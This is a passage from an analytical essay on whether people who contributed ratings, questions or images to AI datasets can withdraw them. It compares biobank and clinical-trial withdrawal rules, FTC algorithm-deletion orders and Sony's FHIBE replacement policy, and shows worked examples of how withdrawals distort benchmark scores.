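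The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki dropped the condition. Its 2013 version lets subjects withdraw consent "at any time without reprisal". The protection from reprisal matters because many research subjects are also patients, who may fear losing their treatment if they leave a study. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which represents biomedical scientists, included a similar promise in its 2002 guidelines. In the United States, federal research rules require consent forms to include such a promise.

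A rater's active part in a study may last twenty minutes. If she can withdraw "at any time", including a year later, her right to withdraw has to cover what the researchers are doing with her material. UNESCO's International Declaration on Human Genetic Data made this explicit in 2003. After a withdrawal, researchers should deal with the person's data and samples "in accordance with the wishes of the person". Melham and colleagues find the same approach in CIOMS guidance that lets people refuse storage and have their material destroyed.

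A supporter of full removal can read this history as a series of responses to new ways of using people's contributions after they have left. Stored tissue and digital records were two of these, and a model trained on the records looks like the next. But the UNESCO wording covers data and samples, and researchers would have to stretch it to cover a result computed from them. Melham and colleagues suggest that the right may by then have reached its "high watermark", and past growth is a weak reason for further growth. Still, the history shows that drafters were willing to extend the right beyond stopping a procedure, which makes it harder to argue that withdrawal has only ever meant leaving the study.

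### Whether contributors can sign the right away

Contributors to many datasets are asked to accept limits on withdrawal in advance. Google's terms for the DICES raters, for instance, let the company keep using de-identified ratings without limitation. Whether such a clause should be binding depends on whether people can give up the right to withdraw.

McConnell (2010), in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, argues that research subjects cannot waive their right to withdraw. An inalienable right is one its holder cannot give up even by free agreement. Most legal systems, for example, do not let people sell themselves into slavery. McConnell is replying partly to Chwang, who argues in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* that subjects may sometimes waive the right. Chwang thinks we should presume that people can waive their rights, and that stopping them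 for their own good is unjustified paternalism. He then considers whether research is a special case, for example because a waiver might exploit the subject.

Chwang's position is attractive where people know what they are agreeing to. It may be reasonable to hold someone to a clear, well-paid commitment to complete a trial. But neither a rater nor the company can foresee which models the company will train on her votes, or who will use them. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a permanent waiver, even for someone who agrees with Chwang about rights in general.

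Still, if McConnell is right, it follows only that the rater cannot sign away her right to withdraw. That right might let her stop new uses of her contribution without covering a model already trained on it. In a note that is more helpful on this question, McConnell asks what interest a subject could still have in withdrawing from a survey that researchers have already completed. One possibility is that the subject has come to object to the study on moral grounds and does not want to be complicit in it.

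Suppose the rater voted because she wanted chatbots to be more considerate, and then learned that the company was using its reward model to train a system that persuades people to gamble. Deleting her row from a file would not end her part in this. The company would have to remove her vote's influence from the reward model. People who object to being complicit seldom care how large their share was, so this also partly answers the objection that one vote makes no difference. That doesn't mean she remains to blame until the company retrains.

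 She voted without knowing what the company would do, and few people would hold it against her once she had objected.

*Research Participation and the Right to Withdraw* (2005) argues that consent creates a commitment, so competent adults should keep some right to leave, but not always an unconditional one. Other people rely on that commitment, including the OpenAssistant volunteers who replied to one another's messages. Biega and Finck similarly argue that one user's data also trains the system for everyone else, so removing it affects them too.

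Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual subjects, but the other contributors are individual subjects too, so this doesn't fully answer the objection that removal harms them. A better answer is that they have a claim to have their own votes counted, but not those of the rater who withdraws. If the laboratory retrains without her, everyone else's votes still count. If it destroys the model and builds nothing in its place, it wastes their work too. Their interest is therefore a reason to prefer retraining to destruction. Retraining still harms other contributors when the person leaving belongs to a small group of raters, because the others wanted the group's views to register and now have fewer people to represent them.

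### American orders to delete algorithms

Supporters of full removal can point to cases where a regulator made companies destroy models along with data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, first did this in 2019, to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on Facebook users. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, quotes the order as covering any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data.

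The 2021 order against Everalbum is closer to the case of a contributor who leaves. According to the FTC, Everalbum told users of its photo storage app, Ever, that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, but it turned the feature on automatically for everyone outside three American states and the European Union. It also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

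The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photographs and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete *face embeddings*, the strings of numbers its software computed from people's faces, unless the user had expressly consented to them by then. It also had 90 days to delete every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, even if every user consented afterward. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had complied.

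The lack of an exception makes sense as a penalty for wrongdoing. Chopra (2021) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and criticized earlier settlements for letting Google, YouTube and Facebook keep technology built on improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this penalty *algorithmic disgorgement*, after the older remedy that makes wrongdoers hand over their profits.

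Later orders also rested on misconduct. In 2022 the FTC acted against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-loss app accepted children as young as eight. The companies had collected children's information without the parental notice and consent that federal rules require. They had to destroy the data unless parents agreed to let them keep it, destroy any algorithms derived from the illegally collected data, and pay $1.5 million. In 2023 the FTC proposed an order requiring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images gathered through its face-recognition system and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

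In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Lee separates orders that respond to how a company made a model from those that respond to harm caused by its use, which resemble a product recall. An ordinary withdrawal fits neither description, because the rater's laboratory collected her votes honestly and its model may be harming nobody. A supporter of full removal could reply that the wrong begins later, when the laboratory keeps running the model without her permission, but this assumes that running the model uses her votes, which is the point in dispute.

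Ever's deactivated users are the closest parallel to contributors who withdraw, and the FTC acted on their behalf by enforcing a promise the company had made. By the same reasoning, an American company that broke a promise to remove departing raters' contributions from its reward models might face a complaint for deception. A company that had promised only to delete their votes from its files would be much less likely to face one.

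The orders show that a regulator can treat a model as a product of its data and require a company to give it up. The FTC has since become less willing to do so. In March 2026 it settled with the dating service OkCupid, which it alleged had breached its own privacy policy by giving an outside company nearly three million users' photographs. The settlement bars OkCupid from misrepresenting its practices but does not require anyone to delete anything. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people regard deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", although he did not rule them out.

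Clarifai, the company that received the photographs, deleted them anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that it also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the face-recognition models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Companies rarely give up models without being ordered to, but Clarifai did so after political pressure, and the case involved millions of photographs rather than one person's change of mind.

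### Whether a strong right would leave contributors with less

A maintainer that expects to lose a reward model over one emailed withdrawal request can destroy the file linking votes to people as soon as collection ends, so that nobody can match a request to a record. The researchers who collected students' ChatGPT histories kept no such link. The maintainer can also stop asking people and get its preference labels from another model, as many teams already do. Either way, contributors could lose the control that the right to withdraw was meant to strengthen.

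McConnell's argument is little help here. It rules out asking a contributor to waive her right, but a maintainer who destroys the key file makes that right unusable without asking her to waive it. A law could require maintainers to keep the file, but they would then have to store identifying information for years, including information about people who would rather have it deleted.

The danger is smaller if the right is less expensive to honour. A maintainer could keep the key file separately under restricted access, retrain on a published schedule, and leave out everyone who had withdrawn since the last round. The expense would depend on the schedule, not the number of withdrawal requests. People might also be more willing to contribute intimate conversations if they knew they could remove them later. The rater would have to accept that the old model stayed in service for some months after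 she left, although a strict version of the continuing-use argument would rule this out.

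## The case for stopping future use only, as biobanks do

A *biobank* stores donors' blood and tissue, along with information about their health and lives, and supplies this material to researchers. A modern biobank may follow a large group of volunteers for decades. Melham and colleagues quote a British definition, which says that a biobank holds material "for potential research use beyond the life of a specific project". Researchers whom a donor never meets may still be studying her samples and answers after her death.

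Biobanks had to decide what withdrawal means long before people began ranking chatbots. A patient who withdraws from a drug trial stops taking the drug, so her withdrawal takes effect at once. Withdrawal is harder to define for a biobank donor, because her blood and records are already stored, and researchers in several countries may have merged her data with that of thousands of other people. Most biobanks settled on stopping future use only.

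International guidance developed in the same direction. CIOMS, the biomedical scientists' council, first dealt with consent in biobanks in its 2009 guidelines on epidemiological studies. According to Melham and colleagues, researchers must stop collecting new data about anyone who withdraws, but they may choose whether to remove what they have already stored. If they don't intend to remove it, they must say so clearly at the start. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei gives donors more. They may ask a biobank at any time to withdraw their identifiable data and samples, but the right "applies to future use of the data and biological materials" (quoted in Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025, *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*).

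### Three levels of withdrawal

UK Biobank and the Swedish biobank LifeGene let participants choose how far to withdraw. Under *no further contact*, UK Biobank stops contacting a participant but keeps using her data and adding to it from her medical records. Under *no further access*, it also stops consulting her records. Under *no further use*, it also stops supplying her data to researchers and destroys the samples it still has.

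Not all of these levels have an equivalent in preference data. Most raters contribute once, so the laboratory has nothing more to collect from them. The middle level, "no further access", matters mainly for sources that keep collecting data, such as the ShareLM browser extension, where a user in effect chooses it by uninstalling. A rater who asks a laboratory to withdraw her votes wants "no further use".

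Biobanks differ most over studies that are already under way. In the policies that Melham and colleagues compared in 2014, the Norwegian biobank HUNT deleted a withdrawing participant's data and destroyed her samples, but let ongoing projects keep their de-identified copies. HUNT explained that its partners needed to know they could finish what they had started. CARTaGENE, in Canada, closed a withdrawing participant's data to new researchers but left it in current and completed studies. UK Biobank warned participants that it could not remove their information from analyses already done, might fail to trace every remnant of a sample it had sent out, and would keep some information for audit.

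LifeGene also kept a small record of each person who left, separate from the database it shared with researchers. It did this to avoid contacting them again and to study why people withdraw and how withdrawals affect research findings. A benchmark maintainer who deletes every trace of departing raters cannot do the same.

Other biobanks have slightly different rules for what happens when a donor withdraws. *Study protocol for the St James's Hospital, Tallaght University Hospital, Trinity College* (O'Doherty, Hendricken Phelan and colleagues, 2022) describes an Irish biobank for COVID-19 research. When a patient withdraws, it asks researchers who have received the patient's material to destroy whatever they haven't used, but results from data they have already analysed stay in use. American best practice is less strict, according to *Developing a Simplified Consent Form for Biobanking* (Beskow,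 Friedman and colleagues, 2010). Donors must be able to withdraw what is left of a specimen, but the biobank need not recall what it has distributed. The paper also lists an option in which the biobank keeps the sample and destroys the link between its code and the donor's name.

Melham and colleagues would like donors to have more specific choices, such as leaving one kind of research while staying in another, or rejoining later. The rater who objected to a gambling chatbot might well choose to leave her votes in the public ranking but withdraw them from the training of reward models. The maintainer would then have to record a separate permission for each use, and everyone who took a copy of the data would have to respect those permissions.

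### How UK Biobank now enforces withdrawals

Since the 2014 comparison, UK Biobank has changed how it carries out withdrawals. Researchers can work with its data on an online platform supplied by the company DNAnexus. According to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, researchers have been able to update their projects voluntarily since October 2025 to remove people who have withdrawn. DNAnexus began enforcing the updates on 1 April 2026.

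DNAnexus emails researchers at least two weeks before it enforces an update, and a settings page shows how many days they have left. On the enforcement date, the project loses every file that covers the whole study population and includes the withdrawn person, such as the files that list the people in a genetic dataset. It also loses the database that researchers search to select groups of participants. Researchers get both back once they complete the update, and the whole process takes one or two days.

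UK Biobank's rule is stricter than HUNT's because it in effect treats a new analysis, not just a new project, as future use. HUNT let a project that had begun before the withdrawal keep its data to the end. UK Biobank wants researchers to stop analysing a withdrawn person's data, or keeping it in their working files, except where its policy expressly allows this. A team halfway through a three-year project may therefore rerun last month's analysis and get a slightly different answer.

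UK Biobank can enforce its rule because researchers' files are on a platform it controls, and researchers have a strong reason to comply if they can't continue without the update. A laboratory that lets anyone download its votes can't enforce such a rule. It would have some control if it kept the votes or test questions on its own server and let outsiders submit models or analyses to run there. But fewer people could then inspect the data, and allowing inspection is one of the main reasons for publishing a benchmark.

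### Why drug trials keep the data

The US Food and Drug Administration has a firmer rule than any of these biobanks. In 2008 guidance, it told researchers that the data they gather on a subject before she withdraws from a trial must stay in the trial's database, even if she asks them to remove it.

The FDA wants trials to keep the data already collected from patients who withdraw, because removing it could make an unsafe drug look safe. Suppose 100 patients take a new drug and 20 of them have severe nausea. If 15 of those 20 withdraw and take their data with them, the trial will show 5 cases among 85 patients. The rate falls from 20% to about 6%, and doctors will rely on the lower figure when they prescribe the drug. The patients who stayed are also worse off, because they took a risk to produce a result that is now wrong.

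The Department of Health and Human Services issued more flexible guidance in 2010 for research that the US government conducts or funds. Researchers may keep and analyse what they collected before a withdrawal, including identifiable information, but they may also agree to destroy it or leave it out of their analysis. A trial that falls under both sets of rules must follow the FDA's.

The FDA's argument applies well to safety evaluations. A rater who finds a chatbot's answers distressing may be more likely to leave the study, and if the laboratory deletes her ratings, the chatbot will appear less distressing than it was. The argument is weaker for ranking chatbots by how pleasing their emails are, since nobody's health depends on the result. Trial data also goes to a regulator under strict controls, whereas many preference datasets are open to anyone. The FDA's argument supports counting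 a departed rater's ratings, but it doesn't require the laboratory to keep publishing her record, so the laboratory could include her ratings in the published average and remove her data from the public file.

### What the right to withdraw protects

Melham and colleagues argue that a donor consents to a system of governance. She cannot approve each study, because most have not been planned when she donates, so she leaves those decisions to the biobank and its ethics committees. A defender of future-only withdrawal can add that when she withdraws, the biobank loses its authority to make further decisions about her material, but it had that authority when it made the earlier ones.

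Melham and colleagues justify the limit mostly on practical grounds. Past uses cannot be undone, they write, so withdrawal has to concern uses that have not begun. That is true of a published summary of many people's health, but the operator of a Bradley–Terry ranking can refit it in minutes without the departed rater's votes. Defenders of the limit for rankings therefore have to rely on the permission the rater gave at the time, or on the interests of people who have since used the results.

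Melham and colleagues also quote the bioethicist Holm, whose 2011 article proposes a rethink of withdrawal for biobanks. Holm writes that the right to withdraw, as commentators now understand it, is "unconditional and requires no explanation or justification". A future-only rule is compatible with that description, because the donor may still leave whenever she likes without giving a reason. The description doesn't specify how much past use her withdrawal must undo.

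Whether withdrawal should stop only future use depends on what the right to withdraw is for. *The Right to Withdraw from Research* (Schaefer and Wertheimer, 2010) gives five reasons for letting people leave a study without penalty. First, researchers know much more than subjects do about the risks. Second, even a well-informed subject may find the study far more unpleasant than she could have predicted. Third, researchers can recruit extra people in case some leave, but a subject cannot spread her own risk over many studies. Fourth, society gives people's bodies special protection. Fifth, the public is more likely to trust researchers if subjects are free to leave.

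Most of these reasons concern what could happen to a subject who had to stay. A rater who has finished voting will read no more disturbing answers, and deleting her votes won't undo her exposure to the ones she has already read. Schaefer and Wertheimer conclude that extending their reasons to cover control of data already collected would require "considerable distortion". The Irish Council for Bioethics had suggested that a person's biometric data is part of the person and deserves the same protection as the body. Schaefer and Wertheimer reply that we don't think of our hair as still part of us after it has been cut off.

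They accept that people might have a separate right over their data, and discuss three possible grounds for it: discrimination, privacy and property. The first two give a rater good reason to want her prompts removed from a public file if they mention an illness or a political opinion, but deleting them from the file addresses that concern. A ranking reveals nothing about her, and the same is probably true of a reward model trained on votes between supplied answers. If her votes were her property, she might have a claim to a share of the profits, but that is different from a claim to have the model retrained. On these grounds, the biobanks' "no further use" gives her roughly what she is owed.

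In one respect, Schaefer and Wertheimer's reasons extend further in AI than they allow for medical data. The company knows more than the rater about how it will use her votes, and this imbalance continues after her last session. She may learn only years later that her votes helped to train a product she dislikes. That gives her a reason to be able to stop new uses long after she has finished rating, but it is less clear that it gives her a claim over uses that were unobjectionable when they began.

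Schaefer and Wertheimer also dispute the first step in the case for full removal, that consent must last as long as the activity does. They accept that sex requires continuing consent but say that most agreements don't. They imagine a furniture maker who agrees to deliver 500 beds to a new hotel by 1 June or pay a penalty. If the contract required his continuing consent, the hotel could never enforce it.

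Their example is about work that the maker has still to do, but it extends easily to finished work, because he can't recover the beds by changing his mind once the hotel has them. A supporter of full removal would answer that the maker sold the beds, while the laboratory told its raters that they could withdraw at any time. This answer is fair if the consent form says only that, but it is much weaker if the form says plainly that withdrawal will stop new uses and will not change existing rankings or models. Biobanks generally include such a warning. A standard text that Melham and colleagues reproduce, written for biobanks around the world to adapt, tells donors that "it will not be possible to remove your data from analyses" already completed.

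### Cut-off dates and waivers

A stricter version of the biobank rule sets a date after which contributions are final. PRISM's consent form gave participants 14 days to withdraw, and ConfLab's participants had three months. After the deadline, evaluators can publish a dataset that will never change, so every later researcher can test models on the same data.

Consumer law offers a loose precedent. Schaefer and Wertheimer mention the American rule that gives people three days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman and forbids him to offer a discount to customers who give up that right. They use the rule to show why people need protection from decisions they could not fully assess, and they don't propose a similar deadline for research. Still, the rule shows that a right to change one's mind can be strictly protected even if it lasts only a few days.

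Whether a short withdrawal period is fair depends on what someone can find out before it ends. A buyer can decide within three days that she doesn't want a vacuum cleaner. Fourteen days are probably enough for a PRISM participant to regret having told a chatbot about her divorce, but not to find out who will download the conversation or what they will train with it. A deadline is therefore easier to justify for contributors who regret what they said than for those who later discover how others use it. It might be fairer to start the period when the laboratory shows contributors their records as it plans to publish them, with a list of the planned uses.

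Some people should have a second chance to withdraw their data, whatever the deadline. *Sharing and Safeguarding Pediatric Data* describes an approach in which researchers contact people who joined a study as children once they come of age and let them withdraw their data. The same reasoning would cover a chatbot user who was 15 when her conversations entered a dataset. But a maintainer who doesn't know contributors' ages or addresses can't offer her that choice.

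A final contribution is in effect a waiver of the right to withdraw, and Chwang gives the best-known argument for allowing one. He imagines a safe drug that raises blood oxygen levels. Subjects take it and wear a finger clip for five minutes. The drug is so expensive that the researcher can't afford to lose a single subject, so she will run the study only if they all promise to stay. Chwang thinks they should be allowed to make that promise. If the law forbids it, the study doesn't happen, and the people who wanted to take part are worse off because of a rule meant to protect them.

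An evaluator may be in a similar position with a small group of raters, such as the few multiracial raters in DICES. A laboratory might reasonably offer them more money to give up the right to withdraw their ratings. Chwang points out that surveys, unlike some medical research, don't involve intimate access to anyone's body, which removes one common reason for forbidding waivers. He also thinks that because a waiver is irreversible, researchers need to be surer than usual that the subject means it. A waiver buried in a website's terms would be unlikely to meet that standard.

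Chwang's argument depends partly on subjects being able to refuse. He thinks most can, because few people need to take part in research and researchers often struggle to recruit. Schaefer and Wertheimer are less confident. Participants can seldom negotiate a consent form, so researchers might require everyone to sign the waiver, though they leave open whether some studies should be allowed to use one. Whether raters can refuse depends largely on who they are. A visitor to a public ranking site can close the page. Chwang himself makes an exception for people who take part in research as a full-time job, and many professional annotators are in much the same position. They would probably have to sign a waiver to get work.

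*The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples* (2005) finds no explicit argument for this right in the ethical guidelines it examines, although they apply it to stored samples as well as to people. It argues that autonomy, privacy, integrity and trust are good reasons for the right, but that donors should sometimes be able to waive it. In the EU, such a waiver would not bind a contributor if the laboratory relies on her consent as its legal ground for using her personal data.

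A right with no deadline can also fail in practice if people forget they have it. Rothstein and colleagues describe a healthy 25-year-old who gives a blood sample and lets researchers see her future medical records. Years later, those records include a mental illness or domestic violence. She might well say no if someone asked her again, but nobody does, and she no longer remembers signing. Rothstein and colleagues propose that American law should limit access to future records to a fixed period, such as five years, after which researchers would have to ask again. If she refused or could not be found, the researchers would keep the data they already had and receive nothing new.

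Raters have even less to remind them. A person who compared chatbot answers for twenty minutes in 2024 is unlikely to follow what a laboratory does with the votes in 2029. If withdrawal affects only future uses, she can't decide sensibly whether to withdraw unless someone tells her what those uses are. An annual email would be enough if the laboratory still has her address. Some laboratories promised, for good reasons, never to collect addresses, so they can't send one.

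### What counts as future use of a benchmark

A typical biobank study ends with a published paper, and after that people need the data only to check or extend the work. A benchmark has no such end, because developers run it on each new model, sometimes for years. If a maintainer took HUNT's rule literally and treated the benchmark as one long project, a contributor's withdrawal would never take effect.

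A benchmark is more like the biobank itself, since many projects draw on both, and each test of a new model is like a new study. On this view, a maintainer should remove a withdrawn question before testing the next model and leave the scores of earlier models alone. Those scores still accurately describe how the earlier models did on the old questions. To compare them with new scores, the maintainer needs the per-item results.

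This rule protects people who write questions better than it protects raters. Testing a new model on a question requires showing it the question, which is clearly a new use of the writer's work. But a rater's judgement may have gone into an average years ago. The evaluator can delete her rating and still compare new models with that average, so her opinion affects every new score even though nobody opens her record again.

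Biobank policies don't specify whether such an average counts as part of the store or as a finished result, because a summary in a medical paper isn't normally used to measure anything else. The better reading is that an average in constant use is part of the store, so the maintainer should recalculate it. If one of the 104 raters on DICES withdrew, the share who called a given conversation unsafe would move by less than one percentage point. On a benchmark with three raters per item, however, losing one could turn a two-to-one majority into a tie.

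Reward models are harder to fit into the comparison because, unlike a tube of blood, they don't get used up. Stem cells are a closer parallel because, as *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) notes, a stem cell line can be grown indefinitely, sent all over the world and turned into many other products. Developers can likewise copy a reward model at almost no cost and use it to train one chatbot after another. If future-only withdrawal covered only the votes, a laboratory could train a new chatbot with the old reward model five years after the rater had left.

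A defender of future-only withdrawal could treat the reward model as finished work and allow any use of it. That is simple, but it leaves the rater with no answer when the company starts training its gambling chatbot. The defender could instead adopt the biobanks' distinction between current and new projects. The laboratory could then keep its existing chatbots in service and complete a training run that had already started, as HUNT let its partners complete their studies. It would train the next chatbot with a reward model fitted without the rater's votes. This version meets much of the objection about complicity, though it requires some of the retraining that made full removal look more expensive than future-only withdrawal.

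Checking old results needs separate treatment, because rerunning last year's ranking on last year's votes is a new analysis, which a strict rule would forbid. Biobanks make a partial exception, and Melham and colleagues consider at least an archival record of completed research necessary for integrity and audit. An evaluator could follow them by keeping a sealed copy that only an auditor may use, if the law allows it. The copy would have to include enough to recalculate the scores, which is more than the administrative note that LifeGene kept.

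However future use is defined, the rule is also easier to apply in a biobank. When a researcher applies for data, someone has to approve the project and can check the list of withdrawals at the same time. Nobody approves a new use of a file that a developer downloaded two years ago, so the developer may use the withdrawn votes in what is clearly a new project and never learn that anyone withdrew consent.

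### The next retraining as a minimum

A proposal in *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* (Kumar and Varshney, 2026) gives future use of a trained model a more definite meaning. The paper covers systems that score faces for attractiveness or predict how a patient will look after plastic surgery. Developers train the scoring systems on photographs and people's ratings of them, so both the people pictured and the raters are contributors.

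Kumar and Varshney want anyone in the photographs to be able to withdraw and have their pictures left out of later training. They acknowledge that removing a picture's influence from a finished model is hard unless developers retrain the model in full, and that nobody has yet validated machine unlearning for governing medical AI. Until someone does, they say, consent forms should at least guarantee that developers will remove the picture before any retraining. Developers should also state that the model already in use will keep what it learned.

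Kumar and Varshney add that raters should also be able to withdraw their ratings from the dataset. They don't repeat the guarantee about retraining for raters, but it would follow in practice, since a developer who trains the next model on the current dataset will train it without the withdrawn ratings. They call their framework aspirational and admit that most tools now in use are commercial products, which the hospital and university committees they have in mind do not oversee.

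The proposal has several advantages as a minimum. It requires no extra training runs, because the developer was going to retrain anyway. The contributor gets a promise that she can understand and that an auditor could check by comparing the list of withdrawals with the new training data. The developer could also make stronger promises later if removing data from a finished model becomes practical.

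The weakness of this guarantee is that the developer controls the timetable. The operator of a public ranking that refits its scores every week would drop a rater's votes within days. A company satisfied with its reward model might not retrain it for years, and could use the rater's votes to train one chatbot after another without breaking the guarantee. A deadline would prevent this. For example, the company might have twelve months to retrain, after which it could not use the old reward model in new projects.

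Benchmarks are never retrained, so their maintainers would have to apply the promise to the next release. If they removed withdrawn questions without adding new ones, the test would get shorter with each release. Removing eight questions from the 77-item test in Long Code Arena would shorten it by more than a tenth.

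## The case for replacing what was withdrawn and releasing a new version

A maintainer can keep a benchmark from shrinking by replacing each withdrawn item with an equivalent one and releasing a new version. The contributor's material leaves the dataset, and later users get a test of the same length with much the same mix of items. Maintainers who do this can let people leave at any time, without a deadline or a waiver, because withdrawals no longer leave the test incomplete.

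The fullest example comes from computer vision. In November 2025 Sony AI, the electronics company's research arm, released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE, pronounced "Feebee"). It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Developers use it to check whether models work equally well for different groups of people at tasks such as finding a face in a picture or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It can also expose stereotypes. When the team asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, what each person in the images did for a living, some of the answers were "thief" and "drug dealer".

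### How FHIBE handles a withdrawal

Everyone pictured in FHIBE may withdraw at any time and for any reason, wherever they live, and keep what Sony's suppliers paid them. In Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), Tiffany Georgievski, a lawyer on the project, says that people's feelings about AI can change and that the team wanted contributors to know "this isn't forever". Jinru Xue, a data engineer, admits worrying that people would withdraw and leave the team with nothing.

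The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how Sony handles deletion requests. Contributors can ask Sony, by email or through the FHIBE website, to delete all or some of their data. Sony then checks their identity and confirms the request. It can check identities because it stores names and email addresses separately from the dataset, whereas PRISM's team told participants that it would collect no contact details. Sony aims to deal with requests within 30 days. It removes the images and their annotations, uploads a new version of the dataset, and emails all users to tell them to delete the old one. Users must register before downloading FHIBE, and its terms require them to delete old versions when told to.

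Xiang and colleagues at Sony also promise to replace a withdrawn image with the one that most closely matches it on key attributes such as pronoun, age group and regional ancestry. Where they can, they will also consider other features that make an image easier or harder for a model. They promise a replacement only "if possible", so a new version might contain fewer images.

Participants agreed that withdrawing could not affect publications, software, algorithms or technology that third parties had already derived from their data. Sony therefore follows the same rule as the biobanks for finished work. FHIBE's terms forbid anyone to train AI on the images, except for tools that detect or reduce bias, so most of what other people derive from FHIBE is scores. This rule therefore affects contributors less than it would in a preference dataset.

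Sony will not keep any individual's data for more than 20 years, even if the person never withdraws, so it will eventually remove every image now in FHIBE. Hutiri and Hoag expect that the project may outlast the 20-year limit as new data replaces old.

Sony's public documents on FHIBE record no version released because someone withdrew, so it is unknown how closely replacements would match what was withdrawn. Sony did tell people to delete old copies in October 2026, apparently for other reasons. It moved FHIBE to a new host, Mozilla Data Collective, and its *Website Terms of Use* (2026) ended all earlier licences and required everyone who had downloaded the dataset from the old site to delete their copies, although they could get it again from the new host. The terms don't mention a withdrawal.

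### What a replacement costs

The FHIBE team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each. It spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. Since only 10,318 images reached the published dataset, each published image cost about $30 to collect, or $74 with the fixed costs included. Neither figure includes the work of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who contributed at various times over two to three years.

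Contributors supplied six images each on average, so replacing one person's images would cost about $180 at the same rate. Sony can easily afford that. It would be harder to keep people available to recruit contributors, check consent forms and review images for as long as the benchmark exists, and few university laboratories could promise to do so.

Sony may not have to collect anything at first. When the team had more images of a group than it needed, it chose at random which to publish, so Sony probably has some left over. About 12,000 images remain after all the exclusions that Xiang and colleagues list, including images that looked as if someone else had submitted them. That is some 1,700 more than they published. But any spare images are likely to come from groups that were easy to recruit. FHIBE has too few older people, whom the suppliers found harder to recruit and offered more money.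 So Sony probably has the fewest spare images of the people whose withdrawal would matter most.

Releasing a new version also burdens users. According to Sony AI's *Data Card*, FHIBE is 182.5 gigabytes compressed. If Sony released a complete new version after every withdrawal, each user would have to download all of it again because about six pictures had changed. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader reports many downloads from a wide variety of institutions within weeks of the release. Sony could avoid most of this burden by sending users only the new files and a list of files to delete.

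It could also release one new version a month, covering everyone who had withdrawn since the last, and still roughly meet its 30-day target. This would give the people leaving some protection. Anyone who compares two versions can see which pictures have disappeared, but a person is less conspicuous if several others leave at once.

### Why a gap can be worse than an imperfect match

Removing a person from a fairness benchmark without replacing them can make a model look fairer than it is. Xiang and colleagues compare how well a model performs on groups of people, and they consider only groups with at least ten members. Among pairs of groups whose results differ significantly, they measure the disparity as

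D = 1 − (median score of the worst group) / (median score of the best group)

Suppose the worst group has a median score of 0.60 and the best has 0.80, so D is 0.25. If the worst group has exactly ten members and one withdraws, the group drops out of the comparison. If the next-worst group has a median of 0.72, D then falls to 0.10, even though the model has not changed. A replacement image would bring the group back to ten only if it showed someone not already in the group.

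Sorting the people in FHIBE by age group, pronoun, detailed ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, and the median group has only nine images. In many groups, one person's withdrawal could remove most of the images. A substitute with the same pronoun, age group and broad region of ancestry may not be close enough, because a different skin tone would put that person in a different group.

### Comparing scores across versions

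At a minimum, maintainers should number their versions and ask everyone who publishes a score to give the version number. Readers can then avoid comparing scores from different versions, but they still can't tell from those scores which of two models is better.

Suppose model A answers 720 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly. Contributors then withdraw 50 questions, 45 of which A had answered correctly. The maintainers don't replace them, and model B later answers 680 of the remaining 950 correctly.

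| | Original 1,000 questions | 950 shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 720 (72.0%) | 675 (71.1%) |
| Model B | not tested | 680 (71.6%) |

On the questions that both models answered, B leads A by five percentage points. But A's published score also includes the withdrawn questions, which were unusually easy for A, and it got 90% of them right. A reader who compares that score, 72.0%, with B's 71.6% will therefore wrongly conclude that B is slightly worse.

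The gaps of 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points are too small to mean much. If the questions are a random sample of all the questions the maintainers might have asked, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 1.5 points here. Per-item results allow a more precise test, because only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the difference between their scores. If B alone was right on 55 questions and A alone was right on 50, the standard error of the difference is about √105/950, or 1.1 points. That is still twice B's lead, so the test cannot distinguish the two models.

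An evaluator that kept A's per-item results can rescore A by deleting 50 rows and adding up the rest. It can therefore delete the old version if told to and still make a fair comparison.

Xiang and colleagues could calculate a score for each image in seven of their eight specialised tasks, but not in face verification, where a model judges whether two photographs show the same person. The model gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. The evaluator then sets a threshold that only 0.1% of the pairs showing different people pass, and reports the share of same-person pairs that pass it. When someone withdraws, the set of different-person pairs changes, which can move the threshold and reverse the result for a pair that doesn't include that person. To rescore an old model, an evaluator would need the similarity score of every pair, and one of FHIBE's analyses used almost five million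 pairs.

Face verification also shows why a maintainer sometimes has to replace all of a person's photographs when only one is withdrawn. Six photographs of one woman make 15 same-person pairs. If she withdraws one, five of those pairs disappear, and a photograph of somebody else cannot restore them.

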